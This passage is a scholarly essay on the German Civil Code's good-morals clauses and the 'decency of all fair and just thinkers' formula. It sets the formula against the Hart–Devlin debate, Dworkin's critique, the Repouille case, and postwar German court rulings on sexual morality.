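# The "decency of all fair and just thinkers": whose morality good-morals clauses enforce

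## The good-morals clauses and the origin of the formula

In Germany, a contract or will that meets every formal requirement and breaches no statute still has no legal effect if it offends "good morals" (*gute Sitten*). The rule is in the German Civil Code (*Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*, BGB), which came into force in 1900 and governs contracts, liability for harm, property, family relations and inheritance. Other Western legal systems limit freedom of contract in a similar way, often under a name that goes back to the *boni mores* of Roman law. The German courts settled early on a definition that law students still learn, under which a transaction is immoral if it is contrary to the sense of decency of all fair and just thinkers. Lawyers call this the *Anstandsformel*, or decency formula. Judges have tested prostitution contracts, wills in favour of a mistress and gambling debts against good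 morals, and their verdicts have changed over time.

### What the two clauses do

Most statutory rules come with their own standard. The BGB, for example, fixes the age of majority at eighteen, and a judge who knows a person's date of birth can apply that rule without any opinion about maturity. In a general clause, by contrast, the legislature uses an expression with an open meaning and leaves judges to supply the standard. De Vries (2022) explains in *Invalidity Rules in the German Civil Code* that scholars tend to understand such clauses as references that require the judge to look outside the statute, to moral, political or economic criteria. One definition she reports ties these criteria to the assessments "typical of a given social group" but does not specify the group.

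The first of the two clauses that matter here, § 138(1) BGB, is a single sentence: *Ein Rechtsgeschäft, das gegen die guten Sitten verstößt, ist nichtig.* The German justice ministry's English version reads "A legal transaction which is contrary to public policy is void", but "good morals" is closer to the German than "public policy". A legal transaction is any act by which people declare that they want to bring about a legal result, such as a sale, a lease, a guarantee for someone else's debt or a will. If it is void, it never creates any rights and no court will enforce it. A transaction that violates § 138 is void automatically, whereas one that results from a mistake or a threat stands until the person who erred or was threatened chooses to rescind it.

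A second subsection, on usury, makes a transaction void if one party exploits another's predicament, inexperience, lack of judgement or weakness of will to obtain an advantage clearly out of proportion to what he gives in return. Courts apply the first subsection to oppressive bargains that do not meet these conditions, for instance where one side dominates the market.

§ 826 BGB applies the same standard to conduct. Anyone who intentionally harms another person in a way that offends good morals must pay damages. § 826 therefore limits the freedom to act, whereas § 138 limits the freedom to arrange one's own legal affairs. Under § 826 the court orders someone to pay, rather than refusing to enforce a bargain as it does under § 138.

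Both clauses are catch-alls. The BGB has separate rules for transactions that violate a statutory prohibition (§ 134) and for injuries to specific protected interests (§ 823), and these cover many ordinary cases. But a prohibition reaches only as far as its wording, and judges may extend it by analogy only where the legislature left an unintended gap. "Good morals" has no comparable boundary. In *Bedeutung und Wandel des Maßstabs der guten Sitten im Zivil- und Wirtschaftsrecht*, a survey of how the standard has changed, Kischko concludes, with admitted exaggeration, that judges could class almost any behaviour as immoral if somebody constructed the values to support it. The outcome therefore depends on the measure judges use, which the decency formula was meant to provide.

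### What the drafters intended

The formula is older than the code. A first commission published its draft of the BGB in 1888 with an explanatory report, the *Motive*, and the phrase about fair and just thinkers comes from the report's passage on § 705 of that draft, which later became § 826. It began as a comment on the law of damages, where a judge must decide whether one person harmed another in an indecent way, and not as an account of which contracts or wills a court should refuse to recognise.

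According to de Vries, the drafters conceded in the *Motive* that the provision on immoral transactions gave judges a degree of discretion previously unknown in large areas of law, and that mistakes were possible. They trusted the German judiciary to be conscientious and urged judges to use the discretion sparingly.

The liberal politics of the time helps explain this confidence. Liberals held that society set the limits of contractual and commercial freedom through its own moral norms, and that the state only gave those norms legal force. Judges belonged to the propertied middle class whose norms they were to apply, so nobody thought they needed a method for finding out what those norms were. During the debates on the draft, a Reichstag member named Lenzmann called good morals a technical term with a definite meaning.

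A second commission then revised the draft. It considered replacing "against good morals" with "against morality" (*gegen die Sittlichkeit*), but refused. *Sittlichkeit* suggests ethics, the demands of conscience or of a moral doctrine, whereas *Sitten*, the word translated here as "morals", also means customs, the ways in which people actually behave and expect others to behave. According to *Die Formel vom Anstandsgefühl aller billig und gerecht Denkenden in der Rechtsprechung* (Haberstumpf 1976), a dissertation on how the Federal Court of Justice uses the formula, scholars largely agree that the legislature meant the legal morality that people in Germany recognised and practised at the time, rather than an absolute morality or the high ethics of a religion or a philosophical school.

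Scholars agree less about whether the commission meant good morals to include public order. Its minutes record the remark that transactions against public order would mostly also violate the legal or moral order. Kischko infers from this that good morals included public order from the start, so judges could draw on the law's own values as well as society's. Haberstumpf concludes from the same page that good morals were not meant to include public order, at least if the state defines that order, and that standards internal to the law were largely to be excluded.

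The remark fits Kischko's reading somewhat better, because it places the legal order next to the moral order among the things an immoral transaction offends. Gottfried Planck, one of the code's drafters and an early commentator on it, also supports him. Planck wrote in 1903 that a transaction which violates the great principles of modern law, including personal freedom, freedom of conscience and freedom of trade, always violates morality too. Whichever reading of the drafters' intentions is right, later courts drew on both sources.

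### A minimum of decent dealing

In 1918 Andreas von Tuhr, who wrote one of the major early treatises on the BGB, argued that the aim of the legal order could not be to put a refined morality into practice. Its role had to be limited to securing a minimum of moral conduct in legal dealings by refusing legal protection. Kischko treats this view as typical of the older literature. Von Tuhr defined good morals as the precepts of *Sittlichkeit*, the word that the second commission had rejected, but because he reduced those precepts to a minimum, his position differed little from the commission's in practice.

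A merchant who drives a hard bargain, or a father who divides his estate unkindly, may fall well short of what a conscientious person would do and still have made a valid transaction, because courts intervene only when conduct falls below a minimum. The idea of a minimum limits how much courts demand, but it does not determine whose morality they apply. A society with strict sexual conventions may well count sexual propriety as part of the minimum, and a court that follows it will void transactions that a more permissive society would regard as private matters.

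### From damages to contracts

The Reichsgericht (1901), then the highest German court in civil matters, took up the drafters' phrase soon after the code came into force. German lawyers cite the ruling as RGZ 48, 114, after the volume and page of the court's official reports. The ruling concerns § 826, the clause for which the drafters had coined the phrase. Kischko lists it among the decisions on the unfair competition act of 1909, which also used the standard of good morals for almost a century, but it cannot be one of them because the volume appeared eight years before the act.

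In 1912, in RGZ 80, 219, the court used the formula for § 138. De Vries gives 1901 as the starting date for § 138 as well, but that seems to conflate the two steps. The distinction matters because the formula served a different purpose under § 138. In a damages case, the judge can ask whether decent people would treat the victim that way. In many § 138 cases, neither party is a victim. Both wanted the bargain, and the objection comes from the moral opinion of outsiders.

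The formula's wording also misleadingly suggests that the judges first established what decent people think and then applied it. Kischko, relying on a 1971 study by the legal sociologist Gunther Teubner, finds that the Reichsgericht often did not do this in its stated reasons. From the beginning, the court also drew on values contained in the law, for example in cases about contracts that restricted a party's freedom too far or harmed creditors. The formula was loose enough to cover such reasoning, and scholars have offered several competing accounts of what it means.

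### Content, motive and purpose

To apply the decency formula, a judge must know what to measure against it. Some transactions fail on their content alone. Kischko's examples are a contract in which one person submits unconditionally to another's will and a contract in which a party waives basic rights. A contract also fails on its content if it restricts someone so tightly that he loses his economic independence. Such a contract can be void even if he entered into it freely and understood the consequences.

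In other cases a transaction with harmless content is immoral because of its circumstances. Selling a plot of land for far less than its market value is not immoral in itself, but the sale is void if the buyer used a position of power to force the low price or took advantage of the seller's inexperience. Similarly, a debtor may transfer ownership of his goods to a lender as security but keep them on his premises. This normal and lawful arrangement can become immoral if it deceives other creditors, who see the goods and think that the debtor can still pay his debts.

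Courts assess the overall character of a transaction by considering its content, motive and purpose together. In the more recent wording that de Vries quotes, a transaction is immoral if this overall character is incompatible with the fundamental values of the legal and moral order. The court judges the arrangement, not the behaviour of the people who made it.

The test gives motive and purpose a good deal of weight, most of all with wills. A clause naming an heir is about as neutral in content as a legal text can be, so a court that wants to strike it down because of who the heir is must look at why the testator chose that person and what he hoped to achieve, which means judging his private life.

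Courts examine a transaction's content, motive and purpose, but these three elements do not supply the values used to judge it. In 1936 the Reichsgericht held that a transaction with grossly unequal performances, but without the other conditions of usury, is void if the favoured side's sufficiently reprehensible attitude makes it, by its content, motive and purpose, an offence against *gesundes Volksempfinden*, the "healthy feeling of the people". The court examined the same elements as courts do today, but this phrase brought National Socialist principles into the clause. East German judges later read "socialist morality" into the same provision.

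### The Austrian version

Austria's civil code, the ABGB, also makes immoral transactions void (§ 879). The Austrian Supreme Court's standing definition, OGH (1954), is nearly the same as the German one. A transaction offends good morals if it contradicts the *Rechtsgefühl* (sense of right) of the legal community, that is, of all fair and just thinkers. The court's records include a reference to an October 1944 ruling of the German Reichsgericht to the same effect, and Austrian judges were still citing the definition in 2022.

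The Austrian definition differs from the German one in two small ways. It refers to a sense of right, which is nearer to law than a sense of decency, and in 2012 the OGH explained that a transaction can be immoral without breaking any enacted rule if it violates unwritten law, in particular the highest legal principles. It also equates the legal community with the fair and just thinkers, but the two are the same only if every member of the community thinks fairly and justly, or if those who do not are excluded.

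### Which morality?

Conventional morality consists of the moral views a society actually holds; the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called it positive morality. Critical morality consists of the principles for judging those views and the society's institutions. If Haberstumpf is right about the drafters, they had conventional morality in mind and saw little reason to expect a conflict between the two. But their formula refers only to the sense of decency of fair and just people, and a judge cannot determine who those people are by counting opinions.

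## Should courts enforce the morality people hold or a morality they could justify?

### Convention, criticism and private conscience

In *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963), Hart distinguished conventional from critical morality, reviving a pair of terms from the nineteenth-century Utilitarians. He defined conventional morality as "the morality actually accepted and shared by a given social group" and critical morality as the general principles that people use to criticise it and other social institutions. In *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of his earlier book *The Concept of Law*, he had similarly contrasted the "conventional morality" of particular groups with enlightened moral criticism.

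A statement about conventional morality is a statement of fact. The claim that most Germans in 1900 condemned adultery can be true even if they had no good reason to condemn it, and disproving it would take evidence of what they thought. A statement of critical morality is a claim that a principle is sound, and the number of people who accept the principle does not settle whether it is. Hart gives the example of a society that condemns association between white and black people as immoral and punishes it by law. The condemnation is part of that society's conventional morality, but a critic can still say that the society is wrong. Conventional and critical morality often agree. For example, nearly every society forbids murder, and the prohibition is easy to defend.

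A judge's private conscience differs from both conventional and critical morality. A judge may believe that gambling is a sin, although she knows that most of her neighbours gamble and that she could not give an unbeliever any reason to stop. A sceptic may suspect that critical morality is just private conscience under a grander name, since a judge can only use her own judgement to decide which principles are sound. But a judge who appeals to critical morality has to state a general principle, give reasons that others can weigh, and accept what follows from the principle even when she dislikes the result.

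Hart also pointed out that whether the law should enforce conventional morality is itself a question of critical morality. Showing that most people want the law to enforce their morality would not answer it, so a court that defers to public opinion needs a principle that justifies deferring. For Hart, the modern dispute was about whether a society's condemnation of some conduct is in itself a reason to prohibit it. *Enforcing Morality* (2013), an article in the journal *Criminal Law and Philosophy*, describes an older question as more interesting: whether the state may use criminal law to enforce critical morality. A court with a good-morals clause faces both questions, because the statute requires it to apply some moral standard but does not specify which.

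### Devlin's argument and Hart's objections

In 1957 a British government committee under John Wolfenden recommended, by twelve votes to one, that homosexual acts between consenting adults in private should no longer be a crime. It argued that there must be a realm of private morality that is "not the law's business". The judge Patrick Devlin had appeared before the committee and, according to Lee in *Radio, The Listener and The Times*, favoured its reforms, but he objected to its reasoning. Devlin (1959) argued in *The Enforcement of Morals*, a lecture to the British Academy, that nobody can mark off an area of morality that the law may never enter.

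He began from the claim that a society needs a common morality. He thought that shared ideas, including ideas about how members should behave, make a number of people into a society. He gave monogamy as an example. The English adopted it because it was Christian, but it has become part of the structure of their society, and a non-Christian who wants to live in that society must accept it. He argued that a society disintegrates if its members no longer agree about good and evil.

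Hart agreed that no society could exist without rules against killing, stealing and dishonesty. But he thought Devlin had slipped from this claim to a much stronger one, that a society is identical with its morality at a given moment. On that view, a change in English morality would mean that one society had disappeared and another had taken its place. Hart instead compared a change in sexual morals to a peaceful change of constitution, which a society survives and may gain from. He thought Devlin's claim about disintegration, as a statement of fact, deserved no more respect than the emperor Justinian's belief that homosexuality caused earthquakes. He saw no evidence that people who depart from conventional sexual morality are hostile to society in other ways.

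Devlin then had to explain how a lawmaker finds out what the common morality is. He relied on the "reasonable man" of English law, whose judgement "may be largely a matter of feeling", rather than on counting opinions. He also called him the man in the jury box, because society's moral judgement must be one that any twelve people drawn at random could be expected to agree on after discussion. A majority's dislike of a practice is not enough. People must really condemn it, and disgust is a good sign that they do if it is deeply felt and not manufactured. Devlin wanted people to look at the practice calmly and to judge that it injures society, but he did not ask whether they were right. If the reasonable man honestly and dispassionately believes that a practice is immoral and that no right-minded person could think otherwise, it is immoral for the purposes of the law.

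In a BBC radio talk in July 1959, Hart replied that general disgust may have a good foundation but may equally come from prejudice, superstition, ignorance or misunderstanding. Neither the strength nor the sincerity of a feeling shows which of these produced it.

Devlin concluded that because society needs a common morality, it may protect that morality by law, as it protects its government by the law of treason. A man who gets drunk at home every night may harm only himself, but society would have reason to act if half the population did so, and no theory can fix in advance how many people it takes. In practice he recommended restraint. The law should tolerate as much individual freedom as the integrity of society allows, respect privacy where it can, and be slow to act on new moral questions. It should also enforce only a minimum standard of conduct, a position close to von Tuhr's view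 of the German clause.

Hart doubted Devlin's principle that a society may always take the steps it needs to preserve itself. If a society were mainly devoted to cruelly persecuting a racial or religious minority, Hart argued, its disintegration might be morally better than its survival. Devlin could not defend the principle by replying that the English public accepted it, because he had put it forward as valid for any society. That made it a principle of critical morality, which others could criticise.

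Devlin and Hart argued mainly about punishment, and nobody is imprisoned under a good-morals clause. Devlin saw no sharp break between punishing immorality and refusing to enforce immoral agreements. He noted that English courts would not enforce the lease of a house let for immoral purposes, and asked why they should inquire into what happens there if private morality is not the law's business. One can answer that refusing to help differs from punishing. The parties to a void contract may still perform it, so a court needs a weaker justification for refusing to enforce it than for imposing a prison sentence. But the court still needs a justification, because a person who has done her part may go unpaid, a testator may be unable to leave his property as he wants, and under § 826 the court orders someone to pay damages.

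Another of Hart's replies applies more directly to contracts. Devlin had argued that only a moral principle could explain why a victim's consent is no defence to murder or assault. Hart answered that the law may simply protect people against themselves. A German court that voids a contract because it robs one party of his economic independence can give the same reason, without deciding what the public finds disgusting. The choice between conventional and critical morality matters most when neither party wants protection.

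In the mid-1960s criminal-law theorists generally thought that Hart had won his debate with Devlin, but that consensus has not lasted. Gerald Dworkin defended Devlin in *Devlin Was Right* (1999). Lacey reports in *Patrick Devlin's The Enforcement of Morals revisited* (2022) that well over half of the contributors to a journal issue marking fifty years of Hart's book thought Devlin had the better argument.

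### Dworkin's filter

Ronald Dworkin, who later succeeded Hart at Oxford, criticized Devlin on different grounds in "Lord Devlin and the Enforcement of Morals" (*Yale Law Journal*, 1966). He granted that a community's morality counts, but disputed Devlin's account of what a community's morality is. *Objectivity in law and morality* (2014) treats this criticism as one of two early ideas behind Dworkin's mature view that truth in law depends on correct legal argument.

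Dworkin observed that people use "moral position" in two senses. In the anthropologist's sense, it covers whatever attitudes a group's members show about how people should behave. In ordinary argument, people use it to distinguish a moral conviction from a prejudice or a matter of taste, and only a conviction has a claim on the respect of people who disagree. If a man says that homosexuality is immoral, Dworkin would ask why and disqualify four kinds of reason.

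If the man says that homosexuals are not real men, he shows a prejudice, because he relies on a consideration that our conventions exclude from moral judgement. If he says that they make him sick, he reports an emotional aversion, which a moral position is supposed to justify. If he says that homosexual acts weaken the body, he relies on a factual error. If he says that everyone knows it is a sin, he is parroting other people and has no position of his own. Even if his reason avoids these faults, he must be willing to apply it to other cases. If he condemns homosexual acts because they cannot produce children, for example, he should also object to contraception or explain why it is different.

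Dworkin's filter therefore removes much of what Devlin's man in the jury box might feel. The remaining standard is still partly conventional, because it depends on what people believe. It tests how people hold their views and leaves most of the content to them, so a Catholic and a Utilitarian can both pass with opposite views on divorce. If most members of a society sincerely and consistently condemned divorce on religious grounds, their view would count as a moral position even if the religion were false.

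The test for prejudice is harder to classify. If the society's own conventions decide which considerations are out of bounds, a thoroughly racist society need not exclude race, and the test fails where a minority most needs it. If the judge uses a better account of prejudice than the society has, she is applying critical morality. The test for parroting is hard to apply because many people who keep promises and condemn cruelty learned to do so from their parents and would struggle to give another reason. A strict judge might discard so many opinions that no consensus remained, and a lenient one would let through much of what Dworkin wanted to exclude.

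### Repouille's petition

Almost twenty years before Dworkin wrote, the federal appeal court in New York tried to apply a conventional standard and admitted that it did not know how. In *Repouille v. United States* (1947), Judge Learned Hand considered Louis Repouille's petition for American citizenship. The statute required Repouille to show "good moral character" for the five years before he filed.

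On 12 October 1939, Repouille killed his thirteen-year-old son with chloroform. The boy had suffered a brain injury at birth, was blind and mute, had malformed limbs and spent his life in a small crib. Repouille had four other children, whom he supported dutifully, and the court was ready to assume that he acted to make it easier to bring them up. Hand thought the killing was plainly first-degree murder, but the jury found Repouille guilty only of second-degree manslaughter and recommended the "utmost clemency". The trial judge suspended the sentence and put him on probation. Repouille filed for citizenship on 22 September 1944. If he had waited about three weeks, the killing would have fallen outside the five years before his petition, and the court would have admitted him without question. The district judge admitted him anyway, and the government appealed.

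Hand took his test from *United States v. Francioso*, a recent case in which the court had admitted a man who was married to his niece. The test was whether the conduct conformed to "the generally accepted moral conventions current at the time", not whether it met standards the judges might themselves approve. Hand wrote that this was difficult to apply without something like a national Gallup poll. He knew that great numbers of people of unimpeachable virtue thought such a killing morally justifiable. He did not think its being a crime settled the matter, since most people do not treat obedience to law as the final test of conduct, citing the Abolitionists as an example. The jury had evidently felt no moral repulsion, but a Massachusetts offender in a similar case had gone to prison for life.

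Hand conceded that the court was "without means of verifying our conclusion" and that the judges had no authority to apply their own beliefs instead, so their answer could only be tentative. He still felt "reasonably secure" that only a minority of virtuous persons would find the practice justifiable while it remained in private hands, and the court dismissed the petition. It added that Repouille could file a new petition and that the killing would not bar it.

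Hand's standard shifted slightly during the opinion, from conventions that people generally accept to an estimate of what virtuous persons think, and he did not explain how to recognise the virtuous. The German formula also picks out a group of people by their moral quality.

Jerome Frank, the dissenting judge, accepted that precedent required the court to follow public opinion, though he was inclined to think that Congress had meant the attitude of "our ethical leaders". He thought judges could learn that attitude without much difficulty, and he read the majority opinion as indicating that these leaders would agree with the district judge. His main objection was that the majority had overruled the district judge's view of current morals without showing that it knew more about them. Frank wanted to send the case back so that both sides could put reliable information about public attitudes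 on the record. He expected this to be better than guessing, though not to provide certainty.

Frank's remedy would have made the finding about moral opinion more accurate, but it would not have shown that this opinion should decide the case. His preference for ethical leaders is partly an appeal to critical morality, since people presumably count as leaders because they reason well. But a judge would still have to choose the leaders, and might choose the ones who agreed with her. Two years later, in *Schmidt v. United States*, the court quoted its own admission from the earlier case that it could not verify its conclusion.

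### The case for deference

The public cannot vote out judges who void a contract on a principle it rejects, and German judges usually serve until they retire. The statute they apply refers to good morals, and if Haberstumpf is right, the legislature meant the morality that people recognised and practised. In that case, a judge who follows public opinion can also claim to follow the legislature.

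Deference to moral opinion is democratic only as long as it does not override decisions that elected representatives have made. Nobody enacts a moral convention, whereas a parliament debates a law, settles its wording and can repeal it. A parliament may also decide to leave a disapproved practice alone. In *Shaw v. Director of Public Prosecutions* (1961), the House of Lords upheld a man's conviction for conspiring to corrupt public morals by publishing a directory of prostitutes, although Parliament had refrained from making prostitution itself a crime. Hart feared that the judges had given themselves the power to do what Parliament had not done.

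Conventions may also be easier to predict than philosophy. A woman drafting a will probably knows what her neighbours condemn but cannot know which moral theory a judge will favour. This is an advantage when conventions are clear, but clear cases seldom need a court, and *Repouille* shows what happens when conventions are unclear. Hart complained that after *Shaw* people who acted together could not know beforehand whether a jury would find their conduct immoral. The nearest modern parallel he could think of was a German statute of 1935 that allowed punishment according to "sound popular feeling", an idea the Reichsgericht read into § 138 a year later. Critical morality is hardly more predictable when a question is new, since philosophers disagree at least as much as neighbours do. Under either approach, most of the certainty comes from precedent, once a court has ruled on a type of contract.

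The argument from humility is harder to answer. Judges come from a narrow part of society and may mistake its habits for principles. Devlin took from the jurist Frederick Pollock the idea that common morality contains experience people have accumulated half-consciously, so a rule may serve a purpose nobody can state. A judge who discards the rule because she cannot see its purpose may do harm. But a humble judge can also let the contract stand. Hand was unsure, and he ruled against Repouille because, as the applicant, Repouille had to prove his good character. Under § 138, immorality is an exception to the rule that contracts are valid, so doubt about the moral question is a reason to enforce the bargain.

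### The case against deference

If courts enforce prevailing opinion, they harm people whose way of life the majority dislikes, and those people are usually too few to change that opinion. Devlin did not see how a society that genuinely found the mere presence of homosexuality offensive could be denied the right to eradicate it. In their *Repouille* opinions, the judges discuss at length what virtuous people think of killing a severely disabled child but never mention what disabled people might think. *What the “Good Moral Character” Test Reveals About Eugenics in Immigration Law* (Valdez, 2025) places the case in the history of eugenics.

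A defender of convention can reply that most people, whatever their dislikes, also believe in fairness, in keeping promises and in leaving others alone, and that a court may hold a majority to these professed standards. This helps a minority when the majority's dislikes contradict its own standards, but if the majority is consistently hostile, the minority needs a standard that does not depend on majority opinion, such as constitutional rights.

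Opinion can also be mistaken, and Dworkin's filter removes only some of the mistakes. Judges make mistakes too, and a view that millions have lived by for generations has at least been tested in practice, unlike a judge's new theory. But errors in a judge's theory are easier to correct than errors in popular opinion. If a judge states a principle and her reasons, an appeal court can examine them. If she only reports what decent people feel, an opponent can do little except report a different impression, as Frank complained of his colleagues.

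Moral opinion also changes. Devlin acknowledged that the limits of tolerance shift from one generation to the next, and that laws based on morals are hard to change once the indignation behind them has faded. Parliament legalised private homosexual acts between adult men in England and Wales in 1967, eight years after his lecture. A general clause adapts to such changes better than a detailed statute, because judges can follow opinion without waiting for new legislation. But they may notice a change late, and enforcing the old view in the meantime may help preserve it.

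Even a judge who notices at once that public opinion has changed has to decide which opinion to apply. A man may write a will when nearly everyone would condemn it and die thirty years later, when hardly anyone does. Both attitudes were conventional in their time, so following convention does not settle which one the court should use. The court might choose by appealing to a principle of critical morality, either that people should be able to rely on the standards in force when they acted or that no court should enforce a condemnation that society has given up.

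## Five readings of "all fair and just thinkers"

### The words

The German formula is *das Anstandsgefühl aller billig und gerecht Denkenden*. *Anstandsgefühl*, the sense of decency, is a feeling, which people can have without being able to give reasons for it. But the formula attributes it to *Denkende*, thinkers, who presumably can give reasons. *Aller* means "all", and a court that took it literally could not strike down a contract if even one fair and just thinker found it acceptable. *Billig und gerecht*, "fair and just", limits the group to people of a certain moral quality but gives no way of recognising them.

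Older legal systems sometimes made a standard vivid through an imagined person, such as the careful merchant or the Roman *bonus pater familias*, the good head of a household. Haberstumpf thinks it possible that the fair and just thinker was such a figure in the late nineteenth century, when middle-class society still had a fairly uniform morality. By the 1970s, he reports, people without legal training could not picture much from the phrase, and its odd wording often made new law students smile.

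Courts and scholars therefore had to decide what the formula refers to. Some took it to mean the opinion of most people, some the opinion of the fair-minded, some an objective moral law, and some the values of the legal order. Others concluded that it refers to nothing in particular and leaves the decision to the judge.

### What most people think

On the simplest reading, the standard is the prevailing opinion, and the words "fair and just" are disregarded. This reading fits the liberal expectations behind the code. Haberstumpf names several German authors, including Teubner, who defended a version of it.

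An opinion can prevail as a social norm or simply as a widespread opinion. Teubner defined a social norm as a pattern of behaviour that a group follows, expects, sanctions and regards as legitimate. When someone breaks a norm, others blame him and keep their expectation, whereas they adjust their expectations when he breaks a habit. Often an opinion is widespread but there is no norm, as when consumers dislike a merchant's advertising methods but do nothing about them. Haberstumpf calls such opinions collective value judgements and requires that large or important groups share them.

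A court that adopts the majority reading can look for ordinary evidence, such as the guidelines of a trade association, information from a chamber of commerce or an opinion survey. Haberstumpf expects that judges will seldom need a survey to discover collective value judgements, because they live in the society and take part in its debates. This is optimistic, because he warns elsewhere in the book that judges may mistake the prejudices of the upper middle class for the law of everyone.

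Many German lawyers rejected the majority reading because nobody can infer what people ought to do from what they do. Haberstumpf answers that its defenders need no such inference, because they can argue that the legislature told judges to apply the morality they found, and a social norm already contains a judgement about how people should behave. His answer works if the legislature gave that instruction. It does not help with norms that are themselves objectionable. Critics also pointed out that a profession may hold its members to a far stricter ethic than the law should enforce.

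A survey also cannot settle whose opinion the court should measure. A merchant faces expectations from customers, competitors, business partners and the general public, and these may conflict. Teubner proposed measuring the opinions of the groups that the merchant's conduct affects. He conceded that where these groups disagree and have not worked out a compromise, the judge has to give one of them priority.

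Many scholars doubt that there is a prevailing morality to find. They think the middle-class consensus of 1900 gave way to many different moral outlooks during the twentieth century. Karl Larenz, a leading German writer on private law and legal method, replied that when people change their views, the consensus changes with them but does not disappear. Kischko sides with Larenz and cites several other authors who think that a society has, and needs, a common standard of value. He adds that pluralism seems to work only in societies with a shared foundation, citing the break-up of Yugoslavia and the civil war in Afghanistan as evidence.

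The two civil wars show at most that a society may need a consensus, not that it has one. Larenz's reply is more convincing for a core of cases. Hardly anyone in Germany, whatever their views on religion or sex, would defend a contract in which one person submits unconditionally to another's will. But people agree most easily on general principles, such as that nobody should exploit the weak, and they can still disagree about whether a particular bargain is exploitative. The consensus therefore helps least in the disputes that reach the higher courts.

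### What the fair-minded think

Taken at their word, the drafters wanted judges to consult a better-qualified group than the majority, since otherwise they could have left out "fair and just". In a 1953 case about security for loans, the Federal Court of Justice, West Germany's successor to the Reichsgericht, similarly said that judges must consider the views of honourable merchants, apply an average measure of honesty and decency, and ignore abuses that have spread in particular circles.

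The qualification can change the outcome. Suppose a court asks 100 citizens about a contract under which a company pays a healthy man to take part in a drug trial. If 55 condemn the contract, it is immoral on the majority reading. But 30 of the 55 condemn it only because they falsely believe that participants cannot leave once the trial has begun. If the court disregards those 30, as it would under Dworkin's filter, only 25 of the remaining 70 citizens (about 36 per cent) condemn the contract, so it is valid.

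The reversal depends on how the court applies the filter. The court would have to examine the other 45 as well. If more than 20 of them accepted the contract only because they wrongly believed that the drug had no side effects, fewer than 25 would remain on their side, and a majority would again condemn the contract. The court could also correct the mistake of the 30 and ask them again, instead of excluding them. A majority of the 100 would then condemn the contract only if at least 26 of the 30 still did. If "all" is read literally, the fair-minded have no shared sense of decency that the contract could offend, because the 70 who remain after the original exclusion are divided.

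A court can identify a false belief about drug trials without making a moral judgement. It cannot identify unfairness in the same way, and this leads to the main objection to the reading, that it is circular:

1. A contract is immoral if it offends the sense of decency of fair and just thinkers.
2. To apply this test, a judge has to separate the fair and just thinkers from everyone else.
3. She might separate them by their opinion of the contract itself. If she counts as fair only the people who condemn it, the condemnation follows automatically, and she learns nothing by consulting them.
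4. She might instead separate them by an independent standard of fairness. Then she already has a standard and could apply it to the contract directly.
5. In both cases her own standard of fairness decides the matter, and the thinkers' sense of decency adds nothing.

The fifth step overlooks that a judge can choose people for how they think without first deciding what they should conclude. She might require that they know the facts, have nothing to gain from the result and treat like cases alike. She cannot work out from these conditions whether the drug-trial contract is immoral, so she learns something from the answers of people who meet them. But she has to defend the conditions as a good account of fairness, and she cannot do that by citing what people think. If the group still disagrees, she must add conditions or give up, and each condition she adds brings her closer to choosing the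 answer herself.

Judges in criminal cases did sometimes use this circular reasoning. *Der Alltag in der Nachkriegsgesellschaft* (Kißener and Roth, 2025), a historical study of how the Federal Court of Justice dealt with everyday life after the war, describes a 1952 ruling on a contact advertisement for homosexual men. The law punished the distribution of indecent writings, and the court held that indecency depended on the average feeling of the whole society, not that of the readers. But it also treated only the view of the "normal healthy person" as decisive, which is a different standard, because an average includes people a judge would not call normal.

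In 1958 a defence lawyer in another case about indecent writings argued that society had become more open about sexual morality. The court answered that the law protected the sense of shame of people with normal feelings. It said their circle might have become smaller, but only that circle counted. No change in public opinion could have affected this standard, because anyone who adopted the new view no longer belonged to the circle.

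### An objective moral law

Another reading is that the fair and just are those who recognise what is in fact right. Their opinion would then be evidence of a moral law that exists whether or not anyone accepts it. The Federal Court of Justice took this position most openly in a 1954 criminal decision (BGHSt 6, 46). The judges had to interpret *Unzucht*, an old term for sexual immorality, which they took to refer to moral norms outside the criminal law. The case did not involve a contract or require the decency formula, so the decision shows how the judges understood morality in general.

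A war widow with four children was punished for procuring, the offence of enabling other people's sexual immorality, because she had let her twenty-year-old daughter's fiancé stay overnight in the daughter's room. The question of whether sex between an engaged couple was immoral at all went to the Grand Senate for criminal cases, a panel drawn from the court's criminal divisions, with the court's president, Hermann Weinkauff, presiding.

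The Grand Senate held that it was. It distinguished the moral law from mere conventions, which depend on changing social groups. It said the norms of the moral law are valid in themselves and rest on an existing order of values that people must accept. These norms bind even people who neither follow nor recognise them, and changes in opinion cannot alter their content. The court held that the moral order requires sex to take place within monogamous marriage "because the meaning and the consequence of intercourse is the child".

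The Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf had earlier taken the opposite view. It observed that a considerable part of the population, whose moral seriousness nobody could deny, did not consider such conduct immoral. The court reasoned that a judge should not decide the ethical question for them, and that in a criminal case the milder view had to prevail. The Grand Senate called this "empty relativism" and deplorably wrong.

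On the objective reading, a judge must either derive the moral law from facts about human nature or have direct insight into it, and surveys prove nothing. The Grand Senate's remark about the child is an argument from nature. Haberstumpf considers such arguments circular, because people first declare whatever they approve of to be natural and then derive their approval from nature. The remark also doesn't establish its conclusion, because even if children need married parents, an engaged couple who intend to marry can meet that need.

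The German philosophers Max Scheler and Nicolai Hartmann believed that values form an unchanging order, which people grasp directly by feeling. Haberstumpf objects that their own lists of values differ. A defender can reply that people who miss a value are blind to it, as some people are blind to colours. But there are recognised tests for colour blindness, and colour-blind people accept the results, whereas two people who disagree about ethics get through life equally well and each thinks the other mistaken. A judge who appeals to an objective moral law therefore cannot show the losing party that she has read it correctly, even if such a law exists.

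Kißener and Roth find a "methodological void" in the decision because the judges described the moral law at length but never explained how they had discovered it. In Kißener and Roth's view, the individual judge's moral feeling determined the result. A 1968 *Der Spiegel* interview with the jurist Max Güde, an opponent of the ruling, supports this view. Güde recalled two camps of roughly equal strength at the court and attributed the outcome to Weinkauff's personality.

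As late as 1962, the court punished a couple on similar grounds for tolerating sex between an adult daughter and her fiancé. In a 1969 ruling on the erotic novel *Fanny Hill*, it accepted that good morals change over time. It added that the criminal law has no mandate to impose a moral standard on adults in sexual matters.

### The values of the legal order

A judge who distrusts both opinion surveys and moral insight can look for values in the law. Konstantin Simitis proposed in a comparative study that German lawyers replace "good morals" with *ordre public*, public order, because good-morals clauses serve the same function as the doctrine of public policy in English and American law. He took public order to mean the statutes and the rules that courts and scholars have developed to complete and adapt them to social conditions. He included the values of the constitution, which courts have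 brought into private law through general clauses since the Constitutional Court's Lüth ruling of 1958.

Here a lawyer can prove her case with familiar materials. She cites a statute, a basic right or a line of decisions and argues that the contract defeats that source's purpose. An opponent can check the citation and dispute the argument.

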